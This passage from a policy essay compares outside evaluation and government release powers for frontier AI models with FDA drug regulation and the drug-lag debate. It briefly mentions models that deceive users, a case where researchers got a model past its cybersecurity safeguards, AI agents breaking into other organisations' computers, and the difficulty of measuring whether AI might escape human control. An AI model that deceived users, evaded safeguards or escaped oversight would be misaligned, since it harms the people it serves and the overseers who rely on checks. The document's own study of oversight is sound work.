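| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and selected alignment tests |
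| Publication | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR takes no money from Anthropic but depends on it for office space, computers and permission to stay. Anthropic gives only METR this employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier study narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

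OpenAI, which announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, sets tighter terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the individual members of its team and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. If Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

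Mowshowitz (2026) describes a different obstacle for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs are unavailable and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential to the deal.

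The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

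Von Arx's complaint is important because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask for. An evaluator given a list of approved documents can check the claims in them, but may need to read the staff's everyday messages to find a problem that nobody wrote up.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The first large assessment to appear after the pledges was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had arranged it earlier, separately from the embedded programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

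METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's index of test scores, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This might mean that the index scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

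Much of the data needed to choose between these explanations is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

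Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could increase the risk by helping other developers go faster. The argument is reasonable for methods that competitors could copy. But Anthropic alone decides which details qualify, and it would benefit from keeping them secret even if there were no danger.

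On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer would probably prefer not to publish the second finding, but METR's published review includes it even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

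### Whether publicity restrains developers

Supporters of outside evaluation argue that a developer will behave better if a credible evaluator may contradict it in public. Customers, investors and legislators can punish a company that ignores a warning, even if the evaluator cannot. An evaluator may also catch honest mistakes, which a developer has good reason to correct before release.

There is fairly good evidence that evaluators change how developers test and what they write. OpenAI improved its tests of gpt-oss after the outside review. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and the second version anticipated those revisions (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages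 missing from the public report. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

Publicity may also have improved the terms of access. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. One of Reuters' sources said the talks were already moving in that direction, so the report may not have caused the change.

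The evidence that evaluators affect releases is much weaker. No outside finding stopped a release in any of these cases, and nobody can say how often the prospect of a bad report led a developer to fix a problem or wait. METR's November findings did prompt McCandlish to comment publicly, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis and new safety measures within weeks. This was more than Anthropic had to do, but the company would still choose the measures itself.

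### Whether dependence softens reports

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to study its models has a reason to avoid annoying the developer. If METR published something that Anthropic considered unfair, it might lose access to the models it exists to study. Even without a threat from Anthropic, METR could reasonably decide to publish a mild report this year to keep the chance of finding something worse next year.

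This could make even thorough access much less useful. In the earlier example, evaluators with good access found 80 of the 100 dangerous models. If they kept quiet about half of those, 960 models would appear safe, and 60 of them (about 6 per cent) would be dangerous. That is nearly as bad as the 7 per cent for evaluators who had poor access and reported everything they found.

Gyges thinks METR fails as a check for this reason and others. It has few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access, and METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The disclosure counts in METR's favour but does not remove the conflict. However, few people outside the industry know enough to test these models, and strict conflict-of-interest rules might exclude many of the best evaluators,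 as they might in pathogen research.

A company's staff can also come under pressure. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who think talking to an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less.

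This evidence shows that dependence limits what evaluators can see and publish, but not that it makes them soften their conclusions. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold are some evidence that they don't. But a softened report would be hard to recognise, since readers never see the harsher version, and AI research has no equivalent of the Cochrane review that compared company-sponsored drug trials with others.

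Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, even with perfectly independent evaluators, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. She thinks companies should publish the evidence so that many experts can argue about it. Accountants agree on how to check a company's accounts, so an accountant can certify accounts that the public never sees. But METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outside experts have less reason to accept a private judgement about it.

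Open-weight models make it possible to check whether invited evaluators are too gentle, because laboratories that need nothing from the developer can rerun the tests after the weights are published. If invited evaluators had enough time and access but still regularly reported less danger than these laboratories found, that would be good evidence that the invited evaluators were softening their findings.

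## Government authority to refuse an AI release

METR can publish a warning about a model, but only a government can order a company not to release it. Governments also have several weaker powers, which are easy to confuse with the power to refuse a release.

Suppose officials learn that a company will soon release a model that may be able to break into hospital networks. They could *ask* the company for its test results, or *inspect* the model by running their own tests. They could *delay* the release for a fixed time so hospitals can fix their software. They could *refuse* the release, which keeps the model off the market until the company satisfies them, however long that takes. If the model is already out, they could *withdraw* it by ordering the company to stop offering it.

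A government may hold each of these powers by law or only with the company's consent. If it can't compel disclosure, it gets only the documents the company is willing to share. If it can delay a release but not refuse it, it must allow the release when the delay ends, whatever its tests have found. The power to withdraw a model is weaker than it looks, because the company keeps earning money from the model while officials prepare their case, as the makers of unproven drugs did after 1962.

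### How well approval regulation fits AI

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug because Congress chose approval regulation for drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) think a simple copy of that system would suit frontier AI badly, and they identify four areas of poor fit.

One difficulty in licensing AI models is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule, sold at stated doses for stated diseases, so the pill in the pharmacy is the one that was tested in trials. A developer may change an AI model every few weeks, and its customers may connect it to a web browser or a payroll system. An agency that required a new licence for every change would soon have more applications than it could review, but if changes needed no licence, a company could win approval for a harmless version and add dangerous abilities later.

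Carpenter and Ezell also point to *Knightian uncertainty*, which means that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. A drug trial can show that three patients in 1,000 had a stroke, but no trial can show how often a model will help somebody start an epidemic. With this much uncertainty, nearly every decision would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

Harm from an AI model may also spread beyond its users. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model could help one user release a virus or a self-spreading program. Trials on consenting volunteers cannot measure that risk, which makes drug trials a worse guide to AI. But the risk also makes the power to refuse a release more valuable, because withdrawing the model later would not stop a virus or program that was already spreading.

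The last problem is that many parties shape what a model does. One company trains it, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into a product, whereas a drug has a single sponsor. With open weights, the developer may never have heard of the party doing the fine-tuning.

Carpenter and Ezell think better tests, experiments with different rules and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems, and they don't reject approval regulation for AI. The FDA already has some relevant experience. According to *Certified Safe*, it had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. But those devices have defined medical uses, so they don't pose the hardest problem. *Certified Safe* calls for governments to seriously consider licensing frontier models, but it too recommends making several other reforms first.

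It makes sense to develop tests before requiring a licence, because an agency whose tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones would refuse releases at random. But the tests may never become good enough if nobody has to pass them. Drug companies, for example, ran few adequate trials of effectiveness until Congress required them.

### The American order of June 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration considered reviewing advanced models before release, and Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, compared the idea to drug approval. A draft order from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May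 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

Accounts differ on whether the 90-day preview would have been mandatory. BGR treats it as voluntary and considers the signed order substantially the same document with a shorter window. Even a mandatory preview would by itself have only let the government inspect and delay a release.

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Thirty days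 is about 21 working days, roughly the time the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for an outside evaluation.

The relevant section of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* adds that the government gets no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates. On paper, then, the government can ask and inspect only with the developer's consent. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the president would have needed a statute to create a mandatory permit lawfully, either an existing one, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

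A voluntary review can miss the models that need it most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The NSA's tests concern cyberattacks, so they might not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon.

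### A framework that nobody published

The order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details with developers. The agencies met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders did not even know which models it covered.

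Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* cites an Axios report, based on a leak, that the framework covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. The White House did not comment on the exclusion of open weights. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons for it: users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which makes a safety review largely ineffective, and the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones.

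The safeguards reason is weak because a reviewer can also strip the safeguards and test what remains, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Review before release also matters more for open weights than for a closed model, which the company can switch off. The competitive reason is more plausible, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said the administration is "extremely interested" in building up American open-source AI.

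Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. If the framework excludes open weights, those developers may have had less need to see it, but they can't base their plans on an exclusion they know about only from a leak.

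### The shutdown of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its popular model Fable 5 and a restricted counterpart called Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes how the department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to do this. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

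Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. This argument about marginal risk may have been right. But officials disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders could not compare the government's evidence with Anthropic's.

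Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days of private negotiation. According to the commerce secretary's letter lifting the controls, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations.

During the shutdown, OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

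### Licensing without stated standards

Critics with very different politics concluded that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, argues much the same in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, who had predicted such a regime when Trump signed the order, says the events of June proved him right.

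The government has no stated standards. The NSA's tests are classified and the framework is unpublished. According to Londoño, the government justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no expert report. A developer that wanted to avoid the restrictions Anthropic faced would not know what to change. It may be reasonable to keep some of the tests secret, since details of what a model can attack might help attackers. The Atlantic Council accepts this, but thinks the criteria that expose a company to restrictions should be public.

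The evidence that this is licensing is more mixed. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can release a product. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a licence and the government then made it stop, so that case shows a power to withdraw a product after release. GPT-5.6 is closer to what the critics describe, because OpenAI held back a finished model until officials agreed to a wider release. The order allowed OpenAI to ignore the request, but the company had reason to comply because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

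In June, the government could delay a release because developers feared what it might do to them afterwards. This power is real, but two cases in one month don't show that every developer now needs permission to release a model. If the leak about the framework is accurate, a company that publishes weights has no review to go through, not even a voluntary one.

Calling the arrangement "licensing" also makes it sound more orderly than it was. A drug company can rely on an FDA approval. Londoño reports that Anthropic claimed it had tested Fable 5 with government officials and been assured it was safe before the Commerce Department acted. He thinks the result is worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA has to give technical grounds and follow an established process. He also accuses the FDA of ordering extra reviews for political reasons. Both criticisms can be true, because a published standard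 gives a company something to cite when it challenges a decision, even if it doesn't prevent political decisions.

The government also had a possible conflict of interest. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the company was fighting the designation in court. The dispute doesn't show that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, and Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the department acted for security reasons or in retaliation.

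Using the power in this way may also leave the government with less information. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing test results with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, if what they disclose can trigger a shutdown. Drug sponsors can't withhold their data like that, because they need the FDA's approval and must submit the data to get it.

### What the European Commission can do

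The European Union's AI Act covers *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce their models' risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the office's powers from weakest to strongest. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if its panel of scientific experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model, appoint experts to help and request access to the source code. It can then require the developer to obey the law, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3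 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it orders anything. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic also made promises to get its model back, but it made them in private, and no statute defined what the government could ask for.

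The burden of proof falls largely on the European Commission. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can demand measures against a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If evaluators thought there was a one in five chance that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and further tests could not settle the question, the model would probably stay on the market, although a drug with that much doubt about a fatal side effect would not. To have the model removed, the Commission would probably have to persuade a court that a one in five chance was substantiated enough.

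### Before or after release

A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, but it must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. Officials may therefore hear about a model well before the public does. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the Commission, says that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if those fail.

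Sources disagree on whether the European Commission could force an evaluation before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it could. But in October a Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the rules do not apply while a company is still testing a model. The official made an exception for a model that escapes from its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt even this exception, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

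The official's statement is the better guide to what the Commission will do, since it comes from the body that applies the law. The Commission therefore acts mainly after release, although it can learn about a model and press for changes earlier. The FDA's control starts much sooner, because a sponsor must send the agency a plan before the first volunteer takes the drug.

So far the Commission has only requested information from developers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says they included extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

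On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were possible.

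A regulator that learns about incidents from newspapers cannot withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Christoph also describes the present unit as small, and cites a report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that when the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months, but none led to a fine in the first year. A similar delay would be long in AI, where an open model may match the best closed ones within a few months.

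### Open weights under the AI Act

The European Commission's guidance treats a developer that offers a model for free as a provider under the Act, just like one that sells it, and the rules apply wherever the developer is based.

Under the Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's design and use, need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption does not apply, and the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model would.

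The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the danger a model poses. A smaller model trained heavily on virology could fall below it, and the Commission would have to notice the model before designating it.

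Europe applies its full rules to the most powerful open models, while the American framework reportedly leaves open models out. Europe's approach is better because developers of open models are the least able to correct a mistake. Its weakness is that an order to withdraw an open model would come after people had downloaded it.

### Comparison with the FDA

The table compares the powers as they stood in late 2026. The American column covers federal powers, because state AI safety laws mostly require companies to publish, report or undergo audits.

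| Power or rule | FDA, new drugs | US government, AI models | European Commission, general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The sponsor must submit full reports | Developers share what they choose under the June order | Developers must answer or risk a fine |
| Inspect | The agency can inspect data and systems | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | The Commission can demand access to a model on the market |
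| Delay | The agency can put trials on hold, and sales wait for its decision | Informal requests, as with GPT-5.6 | No waiting period before release |
| Refuse | No sale without approval | The June order creates no such power | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict availability |
| Withdraw | The agency can withdraw approval if a drug is no longer shown to be safe | Export controls, as with Fable 5 | The Commission can order withdrawal or recall, but had reported no use of this by November |
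| Standard | Public, in statute | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | Public, but with broad terms such as "systemic risk" |
| If the evidence is unclear | The drug stays off the market | The model goes on sale unless officials intervene | The model usually stays on the market |
| Challenging a decision | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | Private negotiation in the Fable 5 case | The EU's courts |

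Both governments can remove a model from the market more easily than they can keep it off, whereas the reverse has been true of drugs since 1962. Withdrawal works reasonably well for a closed model, as Anthropic's quick compliance showed, but badly for open weights.

The American government has also acted faster than the European Commission, although it has less explicit authority. It shut down Fable 5 within hours, while the Commission was still asking questions four months after a break-in that affected a company in its market. Clear rules protect companies better from arbitrary decisions, but they do not make the regulator quick or well informed.

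### Bills before the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes 67, so any new law will probably need Republican votes.

Most of the leading bills would let the government stop models in an emergency. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover unreleased models, which the European rules mostly do not cover. But the secretary would have to find that the danger was imminent, so a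 company could still sell an untested model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A model that its developer gives away might never earn that much. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

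Only the Ban Superintelligence Act would create something close to the FDA's power to refuse. Under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could adjust the definition as the technology improved (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The permit would apply to development, which comes before release. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

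None of these bills had become law by early December. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was reworking it and might proceed without her Republican co-author. The administration was still relying on the voluntary accord Trump had announced in September. The companies that signed it agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

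## How independent regulators err

An agency that can refuse products can do so too rarely, causing false approvals, or too often, causing false refusals. A long delay in approving a useful drug is a temporary false refusal, because patients go without the drug until the agency decides. In drug trials, statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a Type I error and rejecting an effective one a Type II error.

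### Why refusing is safer for the agency

If the FDA approves a drug that causes strokes, journalists can find the victims and ask the agency why it approved the drug. People also die if the agency rejects a drug that would have prevented strokes, but nobody knows which of them the drug would have saved. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay critical of the FDA, describes these patients as lying in an "invisible graveyard".

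Politicians respond to the victims they can see. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes an FDA commissioner, Schmidt, who said that his staff could not find a single congressional hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug, but that the hearings on its approvals were too many to count.

The earlier example of an AI developer's incentives also works for an agency if the weights are reversed. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 100 and has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does 10,000 in harm. The expected harm is 50, so society gains 50 on average. If the agency gets credit for only 20 per cent of the benefit but blame for all of the harm, it expects to lose 30 and refuses the release. It will approve such a release only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2 per cent, although society gains whenever the chance is below 1 per cent.

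When the agency wrongly refuses a product, society loses only the benefit forgone, which in this example is less than 80. The selfish developer, who released anything with a risk below 10 per cent, could cause a loss of nearly 900 with a single release. But the agency may make its smaller mistake much more often. If there are 50 products with a 0.5 per cent risk for every one with an 8 per cent risk, the agency forgoes benefits of 2,500 by refusing them all, and prevents a loss of only 700. At these risk levels, the agency does better than the developer only if there are fewer than 14 of the safer products for each dangerous one.

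### Drug lag

By the early 1970s, critics of the FDA were complaining of a *drug lag*, meaning that useful drugs reached American patients later than patients abroad, or never. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971, on the assumption that the two countries had regulated drugs more similarly before 1962. He found that the United States was well behind.

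Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence and surveyed doctors in both countries, because a longer list of drugs is not necessarily a better one. British doctors considered the drugs important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, but those who had generally wanted them. According to Seidman, Wardell concluded that Britain had gained from getting effective drugs sooner and had suffered little extra harm from side effects.

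The FDA at first denied a problem existed. In 1973 Henry Simmons, the head of its Bureau of Drugs, told a Senate subcommittee that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that Americans lacked. As Seidman points out, this was nearly true by definition, since the FDA did not consider a drug known to be safe and effective until it had enough evidence to approve it. Richard Crout, a later head of the bureau, retracted the agency's position in 1974.

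Part of the lag came from a single official. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff told Seidman that one person who could block approvals distrusted the companies and thought doctors already had enough drugs. The agency then removed some of these bottlenecks, and Wardell testified in 1974 that it had improved markedly. Frances Kelsey had used much the same discretion to stop thalidomide, so a rule that prevented one reviewer from blocking a drug might have prevented her from stopping it.

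The critics' examples included two heart drugs available in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. Both could help some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take propranolol, the similar drug sold in the United States. But the lag also protected Americans from practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Wardell wanted to keep drug regulation but have the FDA release some drugs earlier and watch them more closely afterwards. *Regulation and Drug Development*, which he wrote with Lasagna, credits the rules introduced since 1962 with largely ending the practice of giving people new drugs after only skimpy animal tests.

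### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to calculate whether the 1962 amendments had left patients better off. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

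Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments by fitting a model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he blamed the amendments for the whole decline.

This decline would have been good for patients if the missing drugs had been mostly useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have abandoned many new drugs after some experience with them. But the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had an average market share of 8.3 per cent after both one year and four years, and their relative prices had fallen only slightly. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs.

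He then estimated the *consumer surplus*, which is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. A patient who would pay $10 for a prescription that costs $6 gets a surplus of $4. By his estimate, the amendments cost consumers $300–400 million a year in lost surplus from new drugs, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions about the old drugs, the amendments saved $100–150 million in waste, and he thought this figure should be cut by more than half because doctors gradually stopped prescribing ineffective drugs. The net effect was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all the drugs Americans bought.

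The FDA objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. This was true, but Peltzman's model already accounted for the fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. The agency also said the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change.

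The comparison with Britain supports Peltzman's explanation of the decline. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. If researchers everywhere were running out of ideas, introductions should have fallen in both countries.

His estimate of what the missing drugs were worth is less convincing, because it assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. The expert review of older drugs suggests otherwise, since doctors had prescribed some of them for two decades without substantial evidence that they worked. When a patient recovers after taking a useless drug, her doctor has a reason to prescribe it again.

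Peltzman also checked his results against the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. On his most pessimistic reading, they cast doubt on the effectiveness or value for money of 16 of the 80 drugs evaluated from 1960–62, and of nine of the 94 from 1964–70. The waste on these drugs was much smaller than his estimate of the total surplus, which makes it less likely that he had badly underestimated the waste. But he conceded that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, such as a second thalidomide or a cure for leukaemia, which could outweigh everything else in the calculation. There is therefore good evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that they left patients worse off overall.

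### Different thresholds for different diseases

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate how strict a drug trial should be based on what patients stand to lose from an ineffective drug and gain from an effective one. A patient with an untreatable cancer has less to lose and more to gain than a patient with a mild disease. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing and an effective one about an 80 per cent chance.

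Let *c*₁ be the harm to each patient from an ineffective drug's side effects, and *c*₂ the harm from going without an effective drug. Suppose that, before the trial, the drug is as likely to work as not. Approval then has a lower expected harm than rejection if the trial's results are more than *c*₁/*c*₂ times as likely for a drug that works as for one that does not.

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated *c*₂ from the deaths and disability that each disease causes per patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set *c*₁ at 0.07, the corresponding figure for the adverse effects of medical treatment. For pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ is 0.71, so *c*₁/*c*₂ is about 0.1. The regulator should therefore approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless the results are more than ten times as likely for a useless drug as for a good one. The full calculation also sets the size of the trial. A larger trial gives a more reliable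 answer, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer for one that works.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing for an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
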